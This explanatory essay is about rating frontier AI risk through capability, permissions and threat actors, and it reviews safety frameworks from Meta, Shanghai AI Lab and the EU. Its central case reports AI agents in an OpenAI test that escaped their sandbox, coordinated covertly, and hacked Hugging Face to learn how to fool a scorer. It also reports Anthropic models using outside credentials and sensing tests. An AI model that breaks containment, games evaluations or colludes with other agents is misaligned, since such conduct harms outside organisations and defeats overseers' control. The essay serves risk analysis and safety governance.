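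A developer therefore needs a separate rating for each form of release. Fable and Mythos have the same capability, but Fable has millions of unknown users and strong filters, while Mythos has a small, vetted group of users and weak filters. The rating also has to change when the users change. In June, Anthropic roughly quadrupled the number of organizations with access to Mythos Preview without changing the model, so a capability evaluation from April would still have been accurate, but an April estimate of who might misuse the model would have been out of date.

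## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: harm without a human attacker

Screening users can prevent only the harm that users cause. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the agents in the test, without being told to, went beyond their intended boundaries and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. The system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI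 had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for a test.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI allowed two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate at its offices for a total of six days, without payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

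OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and they started looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. The scorer did not actually check their work in the way they feared.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the attack to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of its motives, but these agents discussed cheating so openly that a hidden plan to harm Hugging Face seems unlikely. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators did not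 examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

### What each rating would have shown beforehand

If OpenAI had rated the risk of this test in June, an analyst who rated threat actors would have found no attacker, because the only people involved were OpenAI's own staff doing authorized work. Intent would have been zero in Singer's formula, and so would the threat. Stricter background checks on the staff would have made no difference.

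The analyst could have treated the model itself as the threat actor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, already included "loss of control", a category that covers a model evading its developer's controls. But the analyst would have needed to describe the model's intent. These agents were trying to pass a test, so an analyst looking for a hostile AI might have found as little to worry about as one looking for a hostile employee.

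A rating based on the models' permissions would also have been low. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its benchmarks run "in a highly isolated environment" with limited network access. That was the access OpenAI had granted, but the company acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet".

AISI had a different kind of incident, which someone could have anticipated from a permissions rating. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access during a hacking test because real attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and used that access against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and has since tightened its controls on internet access.

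A capability rating would have shown that OpenAI's test was risky. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, a level that includes automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A model that can do that might also be able to attack the barriers around it. However, Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Most of it came from an internal model that OpenAI was not planning to release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

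A developer runs such a test partly to find out what a model can do, so it has to choose the test's protections before it knows. It also has good reasons to reduce the model's safeguards, since a model that refuses hacking tasks would seem less capable than it is. The safest choice is to design the test's protections for a model considerably more capable than the developer expects.

Tests of single agents can also underestimate what a group of agents can do. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A rating based on one agent would not have reflected this group ability, even though OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the experiments.

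Even an accurate capability rating would not have identified Hugging Face as the victim. The same hacking ability could have harmed OpenAI, a bank or a hospital. The agents chose Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer. To anticipate that, OpenAI would have had to ask what an agent with an impossible task might try, and which outside organizations might have something it could use.

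### Permissions granted and access obtainable

A system's permissions are the access someone has granted it. Its obtainable access also includes anything it could reach by exploiting weaknesses it finds, which can be far more than it was granted if the system is good at hacking.

The code-checking agent from the first example had a low permissions rating, but it had broken into well-defended practice networks. If the company's own barriers are no stronger than the ones in those networks, the low rating is unreliable. The same rating would be reliable for a much weaker model with the same permissions and barriers.

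Capability also depends on access. In July, the agents got assistance from one another that OpenAI had not granted, and this helped them gain further access. A developer that scores capability as high and permissions as low, then multiplies the two, assumes that the model will not use its capability to expand its permissions.

The access a model can obtain also depends on how persistent it is. OpenAI wrote in July that when earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, they "would simply stop and return to the user". A newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Two equally skilled models can therefore gain different amounts of access, and an evaluation that scores only the assigned task will not show the difference.

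Even if the July intrusion happened because OpenAI's isolation was faulty, a developer should assume some chance that better isolation will also fail, and a larger chance for a more capable model. Better barriers help, but on September 20, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its own, another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. An outside tester also saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

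### How often Anthropic's models take outside access

Anthropic has measured how its models behave when a barrier is easy to cross. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security gives the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026):

| Model | Scenarios with use of outside credentials or files |
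|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The sandbox was deliberately weak, so the test mostly measures whether a model will exploit an easy way out, and much less whether it could break through a strong barrier. Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, so it may be able to reach more, even though it tries far less often.

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in one alignment test. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, 3.1 percent is too low an estimate for ordinary work. Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since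 Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and had almost the same result. The differing results for Astra suggest that the situation matters as well.

### OpenAI's new limits on access

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then decided case by case which work could resume. On August 7, when it issued its warning about Astra, OpenAI also announced isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access for its more capable models. By August 18, it was designing its network controls so that one compromised task or service would not by itself give a model unauthorized internet access. That day it also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework.

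Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models that employees were using and on its most advanced training runs. OpenAI estimated that the wider monitoring it required from August added roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varied a good deal. The extra computing is a reason to monitor only capable models, but the developer then has to estimate their capability correctly, which OpenAI had failed to do in July.

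*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the September incident, in which an agent in a training exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI's August rule gave staff only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and closed the gap.

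On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration. The proposal would at least require someone to assess a model like the one in July during training, whether or not the company planned to release it.

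In its November 18 account, OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment, with no live internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
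| Public release | Many more users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developer intends. OpenAI gives a model the fewest permissions when it knows least about how the model behaves, then grants more as it gathers evidence. Risk increases greatly when employees start using the model, because it can then directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build its products. Before employees use it, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

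OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the research environment. This is a direct way to estimate what access a model could obtain, and much better than reading a list of its permissions. It can still miss a route that only a more capable model would find.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. In September, however, most of the delay came before anyone stopped the work. The system now also pauses a research job automatically when it detects that the model has reached the internet, which may be the more useful change. OpenAI also said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

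### Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned behavior, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

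Several warnings preceded the intrusion. Agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On July 1, an OpenAI engineer told a conference that attacks by models "can be intentional or unintentional", as The Stack later reported.

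The dates in early July are harder for OpenAI to explain. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began a security response on July 5, after an internal service that the agents had been misusing became unstable. Wijk and colleagues say the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack started on July 8. California's argument depends heavily on how much OpenAI's staff understood in those three days, since a service can fail for many ordinary reasons.

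The incidents at AISI and Anthropic support OpenAI's claim that others have the same problem. They are good evidence against the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but weak evidence against the charge that it should have foreseen the problem, because a lab should expect a problem that every major lab has identified. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim, but it did not need to know that to monitor the model or secure the test's network.

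## Frameworks that begin with a scenario: Meta, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the EU code of practice

To secure a test like OpenAI's in July, someone first has to imagine that it might harm an outsider. Some safety frameworks start this way, with the developer describing a harm it wants to prevent. The developer then works out the steps that could lead to that harm and tests whether a model could help with them. Developers call this threat modeling. They adapted it from cybersecurity and national security, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Meta, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the European Union each published a document in 2025 that follows this order.

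### Meta's test of what a model uniquely enables

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) lists six outcomes the company wants to prevent, three involving cyberattacks or scams and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it describes one or two threat scenarios and gives examples of the capabilities a model would need. Meta starts with outcomes because capabilities change quickly, while the harms people want to prevent tend to stay the same. An outcome qualifies only if it meets four criteria, all similar to those in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. One criterion is that nobody could achieve the outcome with existing tools.

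The rating depends on how much the model contributes to a scenario. In version 1.1 of Meta's framework, a model was rated Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. A model that gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario was rated High, and Meta would not release it at that level of risk. A model that gave less uplift was rated Moderate, and Meta could release it.

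The word "uniquely" makes the rating depend on other companies' products. Suppose a criminal group cannot carry out a certain attack with ordinary tools, but succeeds 40 percent of the time with Meta's new model. The model uniquely enables the attack. If a rival then releases an equally good model, the group no longer needs Meta's, so Meta's model stops being unique even though its capabilities haven't changed. The rival could reason the same way about its own model, and then neither model would be rated Critical, although both make the attack possible.

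The High rating has a similar weakness. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If those people have the rival's model, Meta's model adds nothing, and Meta could rate it Moderate.

Comparing a model with what is already available is reasonable, since withholding one more copy of a common tool prevents little harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept this argument for models that anyone can download, but warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. The argument also assumes that the other tool is equally easy to misuse. A rival may put strong filters on its model and screen its users, while Meta has released the weights of many of its models.

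Meta had another way to lower a Critical rating. If a model could carry out a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and could lower the model's rating to High in the framework's next version. This check is sensible because completing one step of an attack does not prove that the whole attack would work. But it also lets the company rewrite its rules after a model has crossed a threshold, which Mowshowitz feared AI companies would do.

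### The 2026 revision

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new framework alongside a safety report on a model called Muse Spark. For most purposes, a model now has to "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning it must be a material factor, and two rival models can both meet that standard.

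| Rating | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario: stop development | Could substantially contribute during development, or could uniquely enable a scenario once deployed and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
| High | Gives significant uplift: do not release | Could substantially contribute once deployed: deploy with mitigations |
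| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute: deploy |

Meta also now counts an outcome as new if people could not achieve it without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release no longer makes Meta's model look harmless. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with those of 2023, to much the same effect. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group has existing AI models. Such a study could find no uplift from a model that enables an outcome Meta now counts as new.

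The new version is therefore stricter about what counts as dangerous but more permissive about what Meta may do next. The second change is smaller than the labels make it look, because the 2025 version already called for mitigations to bring a High model down to Moderate, after which Meta could presumably release it. Meta promises to justify changes in its change log, but the April 2026 entry lists them without giving reasons.

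Meta's first scenario is a break-in to a company's network. In 2025 the target had to be fully patched and protected by the best available practices. In 2026 it needs only the security typical of similar targets, so a less capable model can qualify. The break-in must also cause mass casualties or significant financial loss.

Testers begin with simple hacking puzzles and give the model ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower and does not need to test further. This mark is fairly easy to reach. If attempts are independent and the puzzles are equally hard, a model that succeeds on only 13 percent of its attempts will solve about three quarters of the puzzles:

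1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Meta rates a model that reaches 75 percent in any category as provisionally High and holds back the deployment until harder tests are complete. In one test, the model must break into a realistic corporate network of several machines and reach its goal without setting off standard alarms. Meta gives one full success within ten attempts as an example of a result that would make the model High.

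The tests measure capability, but Meta adjusts them for the permissions and access it plans to give. It tests the basic model if the model is for internal use, and adds tools if the model will be offered through an app or a programming interface. If outsiders will be able to retrain the model, Meta retrains it first to see how capable it can become.

Meta specifies no attacker in its network scenario, but introduces one later when it tests its safeguards. For a closed model, it assumes attackers who know the latest jailbreaks, and for open weights it adds attackers who can retrain the model. The biological and chemical scenarios include an attacker, either a small cell with low or moderate skill or a well-resourced group of experts. Meta gives no budget, number of people or amount of time for any of these attackers.

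### Shanghai's three-part analysis

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They analyze each risk in terms of three things: the deployment environment (where and how people use the model, including oversight and local regulations), the threat source (whatever could set off the harm), and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen).

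Environment and threat source are broader than permissions and threat actors. A model's permissions are only part of its environment, and a threat source can be a misaligned model or a careless operator as well as a criminal. An analyst using this scheme in June 2026 could have listed OpenAI's own agents as a threat source without having to show they were hostile.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) applies the scheme to 18 models, 13 with public weights and five from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers drew a red line at outcomes they considered intolerable and a yellow line at threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer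 should suspend development, deployment or both.

Suppose a person with little laboratory experience wants to produce a dangerous virus and keeps failing at one step. That person is the threat source. The environment is a downloaded model on a home computer, where nobody monitors its use. The enabling capability is the model's ability to identify what went wrong, which Shanghai AI Laboratory measured by having models find errors in biological protocols. If the same person had to use a monitored service that can close accounts, the risk would be lower even though the capability would be the same.

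| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offense | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given |

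No model crossed a red line. The biological and chemical result does not show that the models were dangerous, and the researchers wrote that they would need detailed threat modeling to say more. They did not assign collusion to a zone because they could not assess it from the relationship between model capability and risk alone. This suggests that the other zones depended mainly on capability, and that the environment and threat source mattered more for choosing the tests than for rating the results.

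These results are well out of date, since the models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Even then, newer models had lower safety scores than older ones on cyber offense, persuasion and collusion. Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) covers five of the seven risks. It adds more complex cyberattacks and tests of what happens when agents expand their own memory and tools, a change in permissions that people may not have approved. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in August 2026 that the indices in the group's separate risk monitor had risen severalfold. The monitor uses a different measure, so the rise does not show which models would have changed zones.

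The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. Tse and colleagues adapted it for open-weight models that November, in a document from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. They sort the people who might misuse such a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. An open release reaches all four groups at once, and a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some methods of removing dangerous knowledge.

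Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, even if the released version refuses. In the yellow zone, a developer should restrict or stage the release. They cite Z.AI, which gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then to a wider group, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations.

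Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For example, the same model may be less dangerous if DNA suppliers check every order. Including resilience is realistic, but it makes the rating harder to reproduce. They recommend a holistic judgment across all four factors and give no rule for combining them, so two careful analysts could place the same model in different zones. A model also reaches many countries at once, so a developer would have to decide whose resilience to count.

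### The EU code and what is binding

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it describes one way to comply with the AI Act, a binding law that requires providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. METR (2025), in an example framework based mainly on the code, describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Under the Act's timetable, these duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

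*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing the code of practice. A provider that signs must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. In California, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

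Signatories to the EU code of practice must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to look for other risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarizes this process as using evidence that isn't specific to one model and analyzing the nature and sources of each risk. For each risk, signatories develop scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They then compare the result with their own criteria for acceptable risk.

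The code divides the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. A propensity is a way a model tends to behave, such as deceiving users. Affordances include permissions, such as access to tools, and many other circumstances, such as how the provider releases the model, how closely people oversee it, and how many malicious actors might want to misuse it.

In one possible scenario, AI agents might leave an isolated test and break into another company's systems. The relevant capability is hacking, the propensity is the agents' tendency to keep trying when blocked, and the affordances include their network connection and the amount of monitoring. A signatory could analyze all of this without naming a human attacker. If the scenario were a criminal gang using the model to attack a hospital, the signatory would also consider the gang's skill and motives.

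When signatories decide whether one of the specified risks is acceptable, they again focus mainly on capability. They define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add propensities or estimates of harm. In the example of the agents, a signatory could describe persistence carefully in its scenario and still set a threshold based only on hacking skill.

### The December 2025 assessment

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that developers had published. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A developer that copied the best practice on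 every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could make much of the improvement the researchers wanted by adopting one another's practices.

The scores were especially low for defining a risk tolerance, with every developer below 25 percent. A risk tolerance is the greatest risk a developer will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a developer might accept no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. Most developers used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. METR (2025) had noted in March that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

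Stelling and colleagues want developers to use the tolerance to connect two other numbers. One measures how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a hacking test, and the other measures how well the safeguards work. The developer should then explain why that level of safeguards keeps the risk within the tolerance. Meta's 2026 version has some numbers of both kinds. As an example for biology, it requires safe responses to at least 80 percent of the prompts in a refusal test, and to 40 percent when testers use typical jailbreak techniques. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell why 40 percent should be enough. Anthropic went further in August 2026 by estimating probabilities for novel weapons, but those estimates don't set a limit on the risk.

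The scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues focused more on whether a commitment was present than on whether it was good, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. They took their model of good risk management from a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment. A low score therefore shows that a developer departs from that model, but not necessarily that its products are dangerous. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on the choice of model, because a reader can check whether a framework contains a number.

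### Harms that nobody listed

A developer that tests only for listed scenarios can miss harms that are not on its list. Meta acknowledges this, writing that "we cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". Its criteria also exclude anticipated harms if it cannot simulate a path to them. In April 2026 Meta named AI systems that get past an organization's barriers as a danger to study, but set no threshold because the tests were too immature, so a longer list would not have helped with that danger. Three months later, OpenAI's agents got past an organization's barriers.

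Stelling and colleagues scored most developers near zero on their commitments to search for unknown risks. Defense planners had a similar problem with point scenarios, which could distract them from wars unlike the one they had described.

The alternative is to measure what a model can do without specifying the harm. Zhang calls capability evaluation the dominant method of analyzing risk, but a score doesn't indicate risk until someone connects it to a harm. A model that solves 75 percent of a set of hacking puzzles is worrying if the puzzles resemble the step at which most criminals fail, but much less so if the criminals can already break in and mainly struggle to launder the money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accordingly describes capability thresholds as identifying capabilities "relevant to a threat scenario".

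Developers that publish only a capability threshold still have some scenario in mind. OpenAI names no attacker in its Critical threshold, but it specifies attacks on hardened critical systems because it has an idea of what such attacks could do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that frameworks often leave unstated how test results translate into severity and likelihood. Unless a developer writes its scenario down, outsiders have to guess at it rather than argue with it, as GAO had to guess at the decoys in missile defense.

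This is a strong argument against abandoning scenarios, but it does not show that a fixed list is enough. A broad capability test can give a warning before anyone has described the harm. If a model suddenly becomes much better at working for days without help, its developer has a reason to ask what could go wrong, even if no scenario mentions that ability.

For loss of control, Meta partly avoids having to list harms. It watches for the failure of two protections, the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards, because many different disasters could happen only if one or both failed. A developer can also vary the circumstances of each scenario, as Davis recommended for wars, so that an attack nobody described is more likely to resemble one it has tested.

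The list will still need revising. Meta promises to update its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

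## A worked rating that combines capability, permissions and threat actors

A list of scenarios helps a developer decide what to test, but the developer still has to judge which scenarios matter most and whether removing a tool would lower the risk enough. Both judgments require a rough common scale, and expected harm per year is a natural choice. The method proposed below combines capability, permissions and threat actors into an estimate on that scale. It draws largely on published work, and all the numbers in the main example are invented.

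### The formula

For each scenario, the harm that a system adds in a year is

Σ [attempts × (success with the system − success without it) × harm per success] + uninstructed harm

The sum covers each kind of actor. The difference in brackets is the uplift, and uninstructed harm is the damage the system does when nobody has asked it to do any. Anterola and colleagues also compare a world with AI to one without it, but this proposal makes a separate calculation for each kind of actor and adds a term for uninstructed harm.

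That term is easy to forget. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes threat modeling as the part of risk modeling that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm, but OpenAI's July test had no such adversary.

Permissions affect the chance of success and the uninstructed harm rather than having a factor of their own, so the developer repeats the whole calculation for each set of permissions it might grant. The estimates should account for access the system could gain by breaking through a barrier, as well as the access it has been granted.

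The formula assumes that the system changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm from each success. If cheap, automated attacks would attract more criminals, the developer should multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, once with the system and once without it, then subtract the second result from the first.

### A hacking agent with two sets of permissions

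Suppose a developer has built an agent that is good at hacking. With permission set A, it has no network access, so it can only advise a user, who must carry out the attack. With permission set B, it has network access and can run code. Two kinds of actor might misuse the agent.

| | Unskilled criminals | State teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $100 million |
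| Success without the agent | 0.1% | 20% |
| Success with the agent, set A | 0.2% | 22% |
| Success with the agent, set B | 2% | 30% |

The developer expects no uninstructed harm under A and $10 million a year under B, where the agent can reach other people's systems. Under A, the added harm is

criminals: 1,000 × 0.001 × $1 million = $1 million

states: 10 × 0.02 × $100 million = $20 million

total: $21 million

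Under B, it is

criminals: 1,000 × 0.019 × $1 million = $19 million

states: 10 × 0.10 × $100 million = $100 million

uninstructed: $10 million

total: $129 million

Permission set B makes the criminals 20 times as likely to succeed as they are without the agent, and the state teams only 1.5 times as likely, but the state teams account for more than five times as much of the added harm as the criminals do. A developer that compared only these ratios would put most of its effort into stopping the criminals.

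Ratios also fail when nobody currently attempts an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The current number of attempts is zero, so calculating a ratio would mean dividing by zero. Subtraction still works, but someone has to estimate the new number of attempts without any past attempts as a guide.

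### Changing the number of state attempts

The developer can test how much its agent helps with an attack, but it has little way of knowing how many state teams will attempt one. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would affect a ransomware scenario, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that each step would succeed. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

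The obvious check is to vary the number of state attempts and leave everything else alone.

| State attempts per year | Added harm, set A | Added harm, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $39 million |
| 10 | $21 million | $129 million |
| 100 | $201 million | $1,029 million |

B is worse than A in every row. It adds $28 million more than A if states make no attempts, and the gap grows by $8 million with each attempt. The developer can therefore rank the two permission sets by risk without knowing how many attempts states will make. This is a small version of Davis's method of testing an option across many circumstances.

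Suppose the developer has promised to keep the added harm below $50 million a year. Arrangement A stays within that limit for up to 24 state attempts, and arrangement B for up to two. Judging whether either is acceptable therefore requires an assumption about how many attempts states will make.

The ranking is also not very surprising, because B gives the agent everything A does and more. But the extra access is useful to honest customers too. If they gain $60 million a year more from B than from A, B is worth its extra risk only when states make fewer than four attempts. The developer can therefore judge which arrangement is safer without considering the number of attempts, but not which is better overall.

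### What each part of the rating decides

Capability is most useful as a trigger for the review, because a developer can measure it before release without identifying an attacker, as OpenAI did with Astra. If the agent were too weak at hacking to improve any attacker's chances, the misuse part of the sum would be close to zero and a full calculation would be unnecessary.

The developer can't control how many states attempt an attack, but it can set permissions, including whether the agent gets a network connection. With 10 state attempts, changing from B to A reduces the added harm by $108 million. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among the field's priorities. They want permissions that are granular, auditable and based on a written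 policy. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the ranking came from the wider group of experts.

If the developer publishes the model's weights, it should calculate the risk for the widest permissions that any user could give the model.

Assumptions about actors determine how strong the safeguards must be. If there is one state attempt, B is already within the $50 million limit. To meet the limit, the developer must reduce harm by a further 61 percent if there are 10 attempts, or by 95 percent if there are 100.

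The assumptions can also change which safeguard the developer should buy. Suppose it can afford only one of two for B. Identity checks would prevent 90 percent of the harm the agent adds through unskilled criminals but would not stop state teams, which can obtain false papers. Better monitoring would prevent 20 percent of the harm the agent adds through state teams but none of the harm it adds through unskilled criminals.

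| State attempts per year | Harm prevented by identity checks | Harm prevented by monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17.1 million | $2 million |
| 10 | $17.1 million | $20 million |
| 100 | $17.1 million | $200 million |

The better safeguard changes when the expected number of attempts by state actors reaches about nine. A developer that never wrote down how many it expected could choose the wrong safeguard without noticing.

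A developer that wants to sell B also has a reason to assume one attempt a year, because B meets the limit only at the bottom of the range. The developer should therefore publish the range it considered, the evidence for that range and the result at each end.

### Published ways of describing the attacker

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed set of actors. The template helps a developer argue that a model, even without safeguards, is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Each of its risk models combines an actor, a type of attack and a target. The actors fall into seven tiers, five of which are listed below.

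| Tier | Skill | Budget and time for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, little or no security knowledge | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional experience | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
| Moderately resourced state | Many specialists across the field | $1–10 million; several months |
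| Well-resourced state | Specialists across the field and state-level infrastructure | $10 million–$1 billion; years |

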